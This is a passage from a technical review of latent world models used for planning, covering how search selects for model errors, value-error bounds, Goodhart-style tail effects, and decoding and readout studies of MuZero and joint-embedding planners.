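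A low average error can also hide large errors within the region the data covers. If a model underestimates the cost of one plan in 10,000 by 100 and is exact on the rest, its average error is only 0.01, but a search that includes this plan may well choose it. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that the search method makes little difference, because any method that minimises predicted cost concentrates on plans whose cost the model underestimates.

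You et al. go further and conclude that the correlation between training error and success must tend to zero. Their proof shows only that models with low training error aren't guaranteed to extrapolate well. Such models might still tend to extrapolate well, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### What happened to the chosen plans

You et al. trained latent models on PushT and on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Their planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 plans per round, narrowing its search each round much as TD-MPC2 does. Three PushT models that differed only in their random seed had similar validation losses (0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for validation loss and 0.62 for a measure of how well rollouts matched reality on the states the planner reached.

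This evidence is suggestive at best. Each setting had only three seeds, and the validation losses were too close together to predict much, even if a lower loss helps over a wider range. In one run, success fell from 98 to 90 per cent between two successive epochs, so part of the spread may be noise. Choosing models by the better-correlated measure also worked no better than choosing them by success.

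*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the predicted cost of each chosen plan with the cost of the state it reached, using 24 PushT tasks. One planner executed the single best-scoring plan, holding each action for five steps. Its median predicted cost was 0.132, but the median cost of the states it reached was 0.535, about four times as high. Of its five-step movements, 35.4 per cent lay outside the range of the training data, and it solved 6 of the 24 tasks.

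A cross-entropy planner that held its actions in the same way, but executed the average of its best plans, solved 21. Its predicted and reached costs were 0.075 and 0.081, and only 0.7 per cent of its movements left the training range. Yin and colleagues used the same encoder and distance for both costs, so the fourfold gap is prediction error. The two planners also used different search algorithms, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

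Some failures happen because the search never finds a good plan that the model would have scored well, rather than because the model overrates a bad one. When Yin and colleagues changed only how the planner sampled actions, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes across three models and three tasks. At least 74 of the original failures (about 55 per cent) were therefore avoidable with the same models and cost functions.

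To calculate the gap instead of measuring it, You and colleagues assume that the latent dynamics are linear, apart from an error that grows with distance from the data. The twice-the-gap theorem does not need this assumption. If the error is δ₀ on the data and increases by L per unit of distance, and rollouts stray at most r from the data, the loss is at most 2G(δ₀ + Lr), where G measures how much errors from earlier steps grow by the end of the plan. In synthetic tests the calculated bound held but was very loose, with losses of 0.61 and 11.9 against bounds of 20.5 and 564.

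### How the value function sets the cost of a prediction error

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, derived a bound with a separate term for each error. A DeepMDP is a latent model trained to predict the reward and the next latent state. For a given policy,

|Q(s, a) − Q̄(h(s), a)| ≤ (L_R + γ K_V L_P) / (1 − γ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is a real state, a is an action, and h is the encoder.
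- Q(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
- Q̄(h(s), a) is the value that the model computes for the same choice, starting from the encoded latent.
- L_R is the largest error of the reward head on any encoded state and action.
- L_P is the largest distance between the model's distribution of next latents and the distribution of encoded real ones. If the model and the world are deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted latent and the encoded one.
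- K_V is the most that the model's value can change per unit of latent distance.
- γ is the discount.

The formula follows from looking one step ahead. Let Δ be the largest value error. The reward head contributes at most L_R. The error in the predicted next latent changes the value by at most K_V L_P, and the error from the next state onwards is at most Δ. These last two terms arise one step later, so they are discounted by γ. This gives Δ ≤ L_R + γ K_V L_P + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

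The bound multiplies transition error by K_V, which describes how sharply the value function varies. With γ = 0.9, L_R = 0.1, L_P = 0.05 and K_V = 1, the bound is 1.45, of which 1 comes from the reward head and 0.45 from prediction. If K_V is 20 instead, the prediction part rises to 9 and the total to 10, although the transition model is as accurate as before. Similarly, the cup's two-centimetre error is harmless where the value is nearly flat but can determine the outcome at the edge of the shelf.

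K_V depends on the latent dynamics as well as on the scoring side. Gelada and colleagues proved that, for the policy that is optimal in the model, K_V is at most K_R / (1 − γK_P) if γK_P is below 1. Here K_R is the most that the reward can change per unit of latent distance, and K_P is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two latents. With K_R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 1.8 for K_P = 0.5, 10 for K_P = 1, and 100 for K_P = 1.1. Small prediction errors can therefore cause large errors in value even when the reward varies gently, if small differences between latents grow from step to step.

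Unlike a plain latent distance, the product K_V L_P does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the latents. Doubling all the latents doubles L_P but halves K_V, so their product stays the same.

However, L_R and L_P are the largest errors over every state and action, which nobody can measure in a large task. Gelada and colleagues also proved a version with average errors, but it averages over the states that the policy visits, so those errors are also unknown for a plan unlike anything in the data. Both terms are upper limits, so a larger prediction term does not prove that prediction caused more of the actual error.

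### Selection among two independent errors

Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans that are all equally good. Each score contains a prediction error with a standard deviation of 2 and an independent classification error with a standard deviation of 1, both normally distributed with mean zero. Variances add, so the total error has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. On average, the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan's score is about 3.24 × 2.24 ≈ 7.2 too high.

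The two sources contribute to the excess in proportion to their variances, which are 4 for prediction and 1 for classification, so about 5.8 of it comes from prediction errors and 1.4 from classification errors. Prediction errors are typically twice as large as classification errors, but in the chosen plan they are four times as large on average. The classification error is the larger of the two in about 30 per cent of plans drawn at random, but in only about 1 per cent of chosen plans.

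A repair can reduce the excess by less than these shares suggest. If the engineer eliminated all classification error, the excess would fall from 7.2 to 6.5, a reduction of 0.8 instead of 1.4, because the search would then select more strongly for prediction error. Eliminating all prediction error would reduce the excess to 3.2.

Real plans differ in quality, and selection favours good plans as well as lucky ones. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 2, the best score is about 9.7 above average. Of this, 4.3 is real quality, 4.3 is prediction error and 1.1 is classification error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* proposes a Bayesian remedy, which is to shrink each estimate towards its prior expectation. Here that means keeping four ninths of each score's distance from the average. This corrects the forecast but leaves the choice of plan unchanged, because every score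 shrinks by the same proportion. To choose better, the planner would need to know which scores are less reliable.

### When one source has heavier tails

The 4-to-1 split depends on the errors being normal. Normal errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. Of those more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 per cent are more than 5 above it. In their blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Kwa and Thomas use this to explain why a very high total usually combines fairly high values from both sources. If the errors instead have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high total usually comes from one extreme value.

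*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of selection depends on the tail of the error. Let V be true quality and X an independent error, and keep only the cases in which X + V exceeds a threshold. If X has heavy tails and V has sufficiently lighter ones, the average V of the selected cases approaches the average V of all cases as the threshold rises, so in the limit selection favours only larger errors. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected cases grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separately proves that the tail of the error determines whether optimising a measure helps or harms.

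The mathematics applies to any two independent quantities, so V can also stand for the other error. If classification errors have heavy tails and prediction errors are normal, strict enough selection leaves the average prediction error at zero. Classification errors then account for the whole excess, even if their standard deviation is smaller.

Rare large errors can have this effect with 1,000 plans, even if their distribution is not strictly heavy-tailed. Suppose the scoring head in the earlier example also overrates one plan in 1,000, at random, by a further 20 points. The standard deviation of classification errors rises only from 1 to about 1.2, but 63 per cent of searches include at least one such plan, and the planner almost always chooses one. Averaged over many searches, the chosen plan's score contains about 13 points of classification error and 2 of prediction error. Nine times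 out of ten, a test set of 100 plans would include none of these overrated plans, so the fault would go undetected.

If both errors have equally heavy tails, the excess in a chosen plan comes almost entirely from one error or the other. Each bad plan would then have one clear cause, but the cause would vary from plan to plan.

It is not clear how heavy the tails are in latent planners. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two reward models for language, but those models score text, not predicted latents. The possible size of an error also depends on the type of score. A success classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 can't overrate a plan by more than 1, and a distance to a goal can't fall below zero. A value head without such limits can make more extreme errors.

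### When the errors are not independent

In a latent planner, the transition model and the scoring head usually depend on the same encoder. If the encoder leaves out the cup's tilt, both are less accurate, and their errors tend to occur in the same plans.

The two errors can also be negatively correlated, because the head's score for the encoded outcome appears in both terms of the two-term identity with opposite signs. Raising that score moves error from the prediction term to the classification term, as with heads A and B. A head that has learned to compensate for prediction errors can produce this correlation.

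Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out what correlation does to selection. For two jointly normal quantities with variances a and b and covariance c, the share of the first in a very high total is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Setting a = 4 and b = 1 extends the example of 1,000 equally good plans:

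| Correlation between the errors | Excess in the chosen plan's score | From prediction | From classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.5 |

Each error taken alone has the same distribution in all three rows, so separate tests of the transition model and the head would give the same results for every row. However, the average classification error in the chosen plan ranges from 0 to 2.5 across the rows.

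Errors can also depend on how good a plan is. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur in low-quality plans, so strong selection drives quality to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that selection can also fail when errors are light-tailed. In their example, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Plans within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans are scored exactly.

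In this case, almost every very high score belongs to an ordinary plan with a large error, so the average quality of the selected plans stays low no matter how strict the selection is. If the error were equally large for every plan, average quality would keep rising as selection became stricter. A model trained mainly on successful behaviour may have larger errors on ordinary plans, because its training data includes few of them.

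## What decoded and plotted latent states show about MuZero

A model can have correct values with almost any encoding of its latent states, so engineers can't determine from theory alone what MuZero's predicted latents contain. Some researchers plot the latents as points to see whether predicted ones fall in the same places as encoded ones. Others train a decoder and inspect the boards or screens it produces from the latents.

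### Two paths for one episode

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, Joery de Vries, Ken Voskuil and colleagues trained small MuZero agents on two classic control problems. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it rocks an underpowered car back and forth to get it up a hill. The latent states had only four or eight entries. The team plotted them in three dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points spread most.

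They first encoded the whole range of car positions and velocities. The encoded latents formed a curved sheet that kept much of the layout of the real states, although no part of MuZero's loss requires this. The sheet was stretched in some places and squeezed in others, and states with similar values lay together. The encoder placed states far apart if they had almost the same position and velocity but were many moves from each other.

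The team then plotted one successful episode twice. For the first path, the encoder processed every observation. For the second, it processed only the opening observation, and the transition model computed all later latents from the recorded actions. Both paths describe the same car making the same moves, so they would coincide if latent prediction were perfect. Instead, the predicted path ran through a different region of latent space, and the team saw this repeatedly in other runs. PCA can hide a distance between points but can't create one, so the gap is not an artefact of the plot.

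MuZero's loss permits the gap between predicted and encoded latents because it has no term that compares them. The relabelling argument showed that such a gap could exist without affecting any plan, and these trained networks had one. De Vries and colleagues worried that the gap wastes experience, since what a head learns on one kind of latent may not carry over to the other. Short training rollouts may also explain part of the gap. Training on MountainCar applied the transition model only three times in a row, but a successful episode takes many more steps, so the loss did not cover most of the predicted path.

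One remedy tested was a consistency loss, which penalized the squared distance between predicted and encoded latents, with the encoded latents as fixed targets. The other was a decoder that turned predicted latents back into observations, with a penalty on the squared difference from the real ones. The decoder ties the predictions to real observations, but not directly to the encoded latents.

Neither remedy helped on CartPole. Plain MuZero solved the task in roughly 75 per cent of runs, and success dipped when the penalties had a medium weight. On MountainCar, where the agent receives a reward only at the goal, both remedies sped up learning, but plain MuZero reached the same final score. The consistency loss sped up learning more than the other remedy. The plotted paths moved closer together under both remedies and nearly merged under the consistency loss.

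Another test "blindfolded" the agents on MountainCar by showing them the real state only at intervals. All of them, including those without a remedy, still solved the task when they saw the state every tenth step. Predicted latents could therefore lie far from the encoded ones and still lead to good actions. With longer gaps, most agents got worse, and only the one with four latent entries and the consistency loss kept solving the task with up to 200 steps between observations. Each curve comes from a single run, and the team reports large differences between runs, so the results are weak evidence for how the agents rank.

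### What later work confirmed

The 2021 study was the first to examine MuZero's latents, and it used very small tasks. Later that year, Ye and colleagues found the same mismatch in Atari games by a different method. They trained EfficientZero with and without its consistency loss, froze both networks, and fitted a decoder to each. Both decoders reproduced the screen well from encoded latents, but only the decoder for the network trained with the consistency loss reproduced the basic screen from latents predicted one to five steps ahead.

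The loss also improved play far more in these games. Without it, EfficientZero's mean score over 26 games fell from 194 to 88 per cent of the human level, and the median from 109 to 34 per cent. When data was plentiful rather than limited to two hours of play, the team found that the loss's main benefit was faster training.

De Vries and colleagues guessed that tying predicted and encoded latents together helps most when rewards are rare. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero-style planners, suggests that the type of observation matters too. Removing the consistency loss hurt play badly with ordinary images but only slightly in LunarLander, where the agent receives a short list of numbers. In TicTacToe the consistency loss stayed large throughout training, so including it doesn't guarantee that the two kinds of latent will agree. *UniZero* (2024) explains that the 2021 version of the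 loss uses the squared distance between the latents, while EfficientZero's uses the angle between their projections.

### Decoding imagined boards and screens

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of this kind. It covers 9-by-9 Go, 15-by-15 Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The team trained a decoder together with MuZero, and at every step of the five-step training rollouts they penalised the difference between the decoded latent and the real observation. They gave this penalty a weight of 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games, whose images are harder to reproduce. The Atari models also had a consistency loss.

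Encoded latents from recent games decoded well in Go and Gomoku, with the stones in the right places. In the Atari games the outlines were mostly right, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pacman. Positions from the start of training, which the trained agent no longer encountered, decoded worse in all five games.

The team then applied the transition model 1, 5, 10 and 20 times and decoded the results. In the board games, the pictures stayed clear for short rollouts but were blurry by 20 steps. In the Atari games, small moving objects and the score display were the first things to be lost. Guei and colleagues also plotted whole games by applying PCA to the decoded pictures, not the latents. The board-game paths stayed close to the real ones even when the model had predicted every position from the opening. The Atari paths stayed close only for predictions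 five steps ahead, the same length as the training rollouts.

To measure the drift, they took 500 recent and 500 early games of each kind and calculated errors in the observation, latent state, policy, value and, for Atari, reward. The errors mostly grew with the length of the rollout, though in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. In Pong the reward error spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong moments. A model can thus predict that a point will be lost and still have a large reward error at that step.

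The value error in this comparison is the square of the prediction term from the two-term identity, so it contains no information about the classification term.

### Blurred boards with correct values

Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku. The decoded boards were accurate for nodes that a legal game could reach and blurred for nodes that it could not, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after one side had won.

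These nodes exist because MuZero searches below the root without the real rules, which its predecessor, AlphaZero, used to exclude illegal moves throughout the tree and to stop at finished games. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can consult the real game, and lets the search continue past the end of the game. Such nodes become more common near the end of a game, when fewer legal moves remain, and in larger trees.

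In one branch, Black had already won when White completed a row of five. The values still favoured Black, and more strongly at deeper nodes. To check whether this was typical, the team had the model predict 500 recent games from the opening to the last move and for 100 steps beyond it. The predicted values stayed close to the real result for about ten steps past the end and became less accurate after that. Gomoku games usually last 30 to 40 moves, so the latents preserved the result through a rollout several times longer than any in training.

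Guei and colleagues call this surprising, but some of it follows from the training. Schrittwieser and colleagues treated a finished game as a state that never changes again, and trained the network to keep predicting the same value there. If the Gomoku agent was trained the same way, it learned to predict accurate values for the first few steps past the end. The decoder would have had no target for those steps, because no real board exists after the game is over, and its blurred output there may reflect only that.

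A latent state can therefore decode to an inaccurate board and still yield the correct value. Suppose MuZero predicts a Go position 20 moves ahead, and the decoder blurs two stones in a corner, but the value head correctly predicts that Black wins. The decoded board shows a prediction error, but there is none in the output of the value head, which is the only readout that affects the search here. Which readout matters depends on the concept. The blur is harmless if the concept is "Black wins", but perhaps not if it is whether the corner survives.

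An illegal move leads to no real board, so blaming a bad score there on either prediction or classification would be arbitrary, as with Talvitie's impossible explosions. An engineer can still check whether the score misled the search. Past the end of a game, the result is still fixed, so the total error in the value is well defined, even though its division into prediction error and classification error is not.

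### Averaging errors over a subtree

MuZero's search averages the values in the subtree below each move, and Guei and colleagues argue that this is how the agent plays well with an inaccurate model. They write each predicted value as v = μ + δ, where μ is the true expected value of the move and δ is an error. After n visits, the mean is

μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)/n

If the second part shrinks towards zero as n grows, the standard proof that this type of search eventually finds the best move still applies. The team assumes that it shrinks, based on measurements in Go, Gomoku and Pong, but does not prove it.

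For these, they averaged the values of 1, 15 or 30 consecutive predicted latents and compared the result with the average for the encoded latents of the same positions. In Go the error was much lower with 15 or 30 values than with one, probably because predictions that were too high offset others that were too low. Gomoku showed a similar pattern, with errors levelling off at around 0.2. In Pong averaging made no difference. Its errors stayed within a limited range but were consistently biased in one direction.

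Averaging helps less when errors are correlated or share a bias. Suppose each of 15 values has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the errors are independent and average zero, the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.10. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the mean's standard deviation is about 0.29. If all 15 values are too high by 0.3, so is their mean. Predicted latents in one subtree are all computed from the same few vectors, so some correlation between their errors seems likely.

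Errors also cancel less when averaged if they grow with depth. If the errors along a rollout are independent but their variance increases in proportion to the number of steps, the error of their mean never falls below about 0.7 times the error of the first prediction, however long the rollout.

Performance in Pong may have held up because an error shared by all moves leaves their ranking unchanged. But the measurements followed moves from recorded games, whereas a search favours moves that the model overrates, so errors that cancel along recorded games may not cancel during search. The comparison also judged predictions against the value head's own output on encoded latents, so it shows prediction errors cancelling but does not measure the head's errors.

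### Larger searches

Averaging has limits, since a larger search can hurt performance. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move and measured performance in each game as a percentage of its level at 400 simulations. More simulations gave stronger play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

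The original MuZero showed a milder version of this contrast. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and found that it kept improving with up to 10 seconds, matching a search that used the real rules. Across 57 Atari games, its score stopped rising at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. When He and colleagues ran the search on CartPole without the learned policy, extra simulations did little to close the gap between MuZero's model and the true one.

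Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors in the predicted values caused the decline in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. The sweep can't confirm this, because a larger search also gives the value head more chances to overrate a state that the model predicted well. Separating the two explanations requires replacing the transition model while keeping the heads.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had already done this for several games by letting trained MuZero agents search with the real simulator. In Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled at 625 simulations, which suggests that prediction errors had been limiting the agent's performance. But the simulator reveals hidden information, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so the comparison is biased in its favor. Across all the environments, the median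 gain over the baseline was only about 2 percentage points.

Very large searches lowered reward even when the transitions were perfect. In Minipacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man, agents played mazes they had not seen in training. Their reward began to fall at about 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the simulator. Because the simulator's transitions were correct, the drop there had to come from errors in the value and policy heads.

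The same fault became much worse when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move without guidance from the policy and chooses the one with the highest value. Performance fell sharply with both the learned model and the simulator. In the puzzle game Sokoban, which has five possible moves, a five-step search picks the next state that the value head rates highest. This did substantially worse than following the policy with no search, probably because the value head is least accurate for moves the policy rarely makes. A drop in performance with more search therefore does not, on its own, show that the model mispredicted.

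### How far to trust a decoded picture

A decoder trained alongside MuZero changes the model being studied, because the decoder's loss also affects the encoder and the transition model. Guei and colleagues checked that this did not much weaken play. Agents with a decoder were 89 Elo points stronger in Go and 49 points stronger in Gomoku, scored higher in Ms. Pacman (4,529 against 3,733), and did slightly worse in Breakout and Pong. Hamrick and colleagues likewise found that learning to reconstruct observations barely changed MuZero's final performance, but that MuZero usually began to improve sooner and its model became more accurate.

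Agents of similar strength can still have different latents. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder loss while keeping the consistency loss. At a weight of 15, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong and the agent scored 382. Raising the weight to 25 made the pictures much better but didn't improve the agent's score, which was 359. Plain MuZero has no decoder loss, so its latents may decode far worse than any in the study.

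Fitting the decoder afterwards to a frozen network, as Ye and colleagues did, does not change the planner. But a decoder trained only on encoded latents may fail on predicted latents that lie away from them, even when those latents contain all the information. A scoring head may fail in the same way.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) points out that the encoder, the transition model and the decoder can each fail on their own. A missing ball in a predicted Breakout screen is therefore weak evidence about the transition model if the ball is also missing from the encoded screen. *LePlanner* (2026), which describes a controller for a different kind of latent planner, reports that its decoder was nearly perfect on one navigation task. On PushT, however, the decoder could only locate the block and the pusher, which was "not enough to treat blur as evidence about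 the model".

Blur can even be correct in Atari games. The agent sees only the last few frames, which don't always determine what comes next. When they don't, an average of the possible screens may be the best prediction, as it was for the slippery cup. This doesn't explain blur in Go and Gomoku, where the rollout includes both players' moves, so the next board is fully determined.

Cheung and He (2026) describe one way to subtract the decoder's own errors in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They studied joint-embedding planners, not MuZero, and their decoder returns physical quantities such as positions instead of images. They fit the decoder only on encoded latents, freeze it, and apply it to both the encoded and the predicted latent of the same moment. The difference between the two errors is what prediction added. On PushT, about 78 per cent of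 the error was already present in the encoded latents. The figure was 0.3 per cent on TwoRoom and 99.7 per cent on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the decoder could therefore reveal almost nothing about the transition model.

Cheung and He also checked whether unfamiliar latents were causing decoder errors by comparing the added error with the plain distance between predicted and encoded latents. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85 across 15 versions of the PushT model, but only 0.012 across individual predictions. The method can therefore help compare models, but it is much less useful for explaining a single bad plan.

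A sharp decoded image doesn't show that the transition model is accurate either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies planners that first choose intermediate goals. Their predicted latents decoded into plausible images that closely resembled the real ones, yet control still failed. The paper concludes that the failure more likely came from the planning than from latents that carried no information. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because similarity measured over the whole image gives little weight to small details.

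## Experiments that test state readout and predicted effects separately

A decoded screen shows everything at once, so it is hard to tell which of its faults would affect a score. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis instead followed a single physical quantity, checking first whether a model's latents contain it and then whether the model's rollouts change it the way real actions do.

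### Three gates in a fixed order

The main test used the torso speed of Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner from DMControl. The model that Vakalis tested most comes from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026). It is a joint-embedding model whose encoder turns each camera image into 192 numbers. Its training combines a latent prediction loss with a term that prevents collapse by spreading the latents out.

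To read the speed off these latents, Vakalis fitted a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum of the latent's entries with a penalty on large weights. Vakalis fixed this readout and the pass marks in advance, then applied three tests, called gates:

1. At the capture gate, the readout has to recover the current speed from encoded latents of new starting states.
2. At the effect gate, the simulator runs different actions from the same starting state and the encoder observes the real outcomes. The readout has to recover how the actions changed the speed.
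3. At the rollout gate, the transition model predicts the outcomes of the same actions, five time steps ahead, from the same encoded start. Applied to the predicted latents, the readout should show the same changes in speed.

Vakalis compared the result at the rollout gate with a forecast that the actions change nothing and with the readout's error on the real outcomes, which is roughly the error a perfect transition model would have.

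The order of the gates follows from a bound on the error in the quantity after h steps. In slightly simplified notation,

error ≤ B P₀ ε_capture + Σ B P_{t+1} (ε_t + τ_t) + τ_h

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to h − 1, and

- ε_capture is the error in what the latent contains about the starting state;
- ε_t is the transition model's error at step t;
- P₀ and P_{t+1} are the largest factors by which the environment can magnify an error between that moment and the last step;
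- B converts an error in the state into an error in the quantity;
- the τ terms are errors from approximating the quantity with a limited set of functions.

Suppose B is 1, the τ terms are zero, and the environment magnifies errors by at most 10 per cent per step. A capture error of 0.5 can then grow to 0.81 in five steps, while a transition error of 0.02 at every step adds at most 0.12. An engineer who saw only the final error might blame the transition model, although most of the error came from capture. The rollout gate is therefore of little use for a model that has failed the capture gate.

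A model can also pass the capture gate and fail the effect gate. Suppose speeds vary by about 1 metre per second across starting states. A readout that is typically off by 0.6 can still tell a fast runner from a slow one, but if a brief push on one joint changes the speed by only 0.1, the readout's errors may hide the change. Some of the error is the same in both outcomes and cancels when the readings are subtracted, so only a measurement can show whether the effect is readable. If it isn't, the rollout gate can't distinguish a good prediction from a bad one.

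Vakalis tried the procedure on ten artificial systems with known faults before applying it to trained models. In one, the latents held the right information but the dynamics were wrong, and in another the information was missing. The procedure identified the fault correctly in all ten. This shows that the logic works, but not that a linear readout suits any particular trained model.

### Readable speed, wrong effects

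The scores below are R-squared values. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a constant guess, and there is no lower limit. For the effect of an action, Vakalis treats a negative score as worse than predicting no effect. Each model was tested on 96 groups of situations, each with three starting states and six comparisons between actions.

| Task and models | Current state, from encoded latents | Action effect, from real outcomes | Action effect, from rollouts |
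|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel checkpoints | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

All three LeWorldModel checkpoints on Cheetah passed the capture and effect gates but did far worse at the rollout gate than a forecast of no effect. An R-squared of −6.33 means the squared error was 7.33 times the baseline's.

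Vakalis compared the complete change in the latent between actions, as predicted and as encoded from real outcomes, and found that the two pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that the speed readout picks up was nearly orthogonal to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Because speed is a single number, this means the predicted changes in speed were almost unrelated to the real ones.

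Both findings can be true because speed is only one of many directions in the latent space. Suppose an action moves the latent by 10 units in directions unrelated to speed and by 1 unit in the speed direction, and the model predicts 10 and −2. The cosine between the actual and predicted changes is 0.96, so a test of overall latent error would miss that the predicted change in speed has the wrong sign and twice the size.

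A formula from *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* shows how direction and size combine. If g is the size of the predicted effects relative to the real ones and c is the cosine between them, the squared error relative to a forecast of no effect is

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc

With c = 0 and g between 1.7 and 2.6, 1 − Q lies between −6.8 and −2.9, a range that contains all three LeWorldModel scores. If the direction had been right (c = 1), 1 − Q would have been only −1.6 even at g = 2.6. The wrong direction was therefore the main reason for the low scores, and the excess size lowered them further.

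The formula also explains how PreJEPA could do badly without doing worse than a model that predicts no effect. PreJEPA uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, as a fixed encoder and trains only the transition model. Its predicted effects on Cheetah were close to zero. For a given positive cosine, Q is smallest when g equals c, so a model trained on squared error can reduce its error by shrinking its predicted effects when their direction is uncertain. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* reports this shrinkage in LeWorldModel on PushT. Further training on squared error cut the size of the predicted effects 20 model steps ahead from 0.71 to 0.25 of the real size, with no clear improvement in direction.

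On Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins a hinged object, the quantity tested was the object's rotation speed. Of three LeWorldModel runs that differed only in random seed, one did worse than predicting no effect, and the other two captured part of the effect. The architecture therefore does not always fail this badly.

The most extreme scores come from Cheetah, where the readout was weakest. The LeWorldModel readout explained at most a fifth of the variation in real effects there, even when it was given the real outcomes. On Finger Spin it explained over 70 per cent, and the failures were milder. Vakalis also reports that all 11 models did worse on rollouts than on real outcomes. A large enough test would probably find this for any imperfect transition model, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than its existence.

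The rollout score may also include some misreading, because Vakalis fitted the readout only on encoded latents. Vakalis does not rule out that a nonlinear readout would do better. On PushT, Maes and colleagues found that a linear readout recovered the block's angle from encoded latents with a mean squared error of 0.187, and a small neural network reduced this to 0.021.

Misreading the latent is less likely to explain every error, because some errors appear in a comparison that uses no readout. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* ran four plans from the same start and compared the predicted and encoded differences between their outcomes across the whole latent. On TwoRoom, PreJEPA's predicted differences were almost exactly the right size (g = 1.007), but their cosine with the encoded differences was only 0.43, giving a Q of about 1.14. DINO-WM, another planner built on DINOv2 features,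 had a Q of about 1.5. Both did worse than predicting that all four plans end in the same place. PLDM, another latent planner, had a Q of only 0.067 on the same task, so models of this kind can get action effects right.

### A coarser test that favoured the same models

One month earlier, Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, had compared LeWorldModel with TD-MPC2 on Cheetah in a simpler way. Both models predicted five steps ahead under recorded actions. For each quantity in the runner's observations, and for the reward, Vakalis took the difference between the reading from the predicted latent and the reading from the encoded outcome, and divided it by the quantity's normal spread. This is the prediction term of the two-term identity, with a researcher's readout in place of the scoring head. (*The Intervention Gap* describes the comparison as one with the true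 quantity, which would add the readout's own error.)

LeWorldModel, which was trained without rewards, had an average error of 0.384 over three training runs. TD-MPC2, which was trained for the task, had an average error of 0.840, so the ratio of LeWorldModel's error to TD-MPC2's was about 0.46. The ratio fell to 0.395 when Vakalis kept only the seven quantities that could be read well from both models, and it was 0.495 with a small neural network as the readout. A TD-MPC2 model trained on many tasks had about the same error as the single-task one, 0.833.

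Always guessing the average scores 1 on this scale, so TD-MPC2's rollouts were only slightly informative about these quantities. Vakalis concludes only that training on rewards and values doesn't guarantee accurate rollouts. The result doesn't show that training without rewards is better in general, because LeWorldModel covers the five steps in one prediction, while TD-MPC2 applies its transition model five times. The two models also receive different kinds of input, and each version of TD-MPC2 had only one training run.

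LeWorldModel therefore did better than TD-MPC2 on the coarse test but failed the gated one more severely than PreJEPA did, probably because the tests give different weight to the effects of actions. A runner's speed five steps from now depends mostly on how it is moving now. Suppose speeds after five steps have a spread of 1 and an action adds 0.1, but an otherwise perfect model predicts that the action subtracts 0.2. The model's error of 0.3 gives it a good score on the coarse test, but that error is three times the size of the effect, so the R-squared for the effect is about −8.

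Vakalis did not test this explanation, and the two tests also cover different quantities and situations. However, *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* offers some support. In LeWorldModel, 68 to 89 per cent of the latent error five model steps ahead was a shift shared by all plans from the same start, so only a minority of the error could reflect differences between actions.

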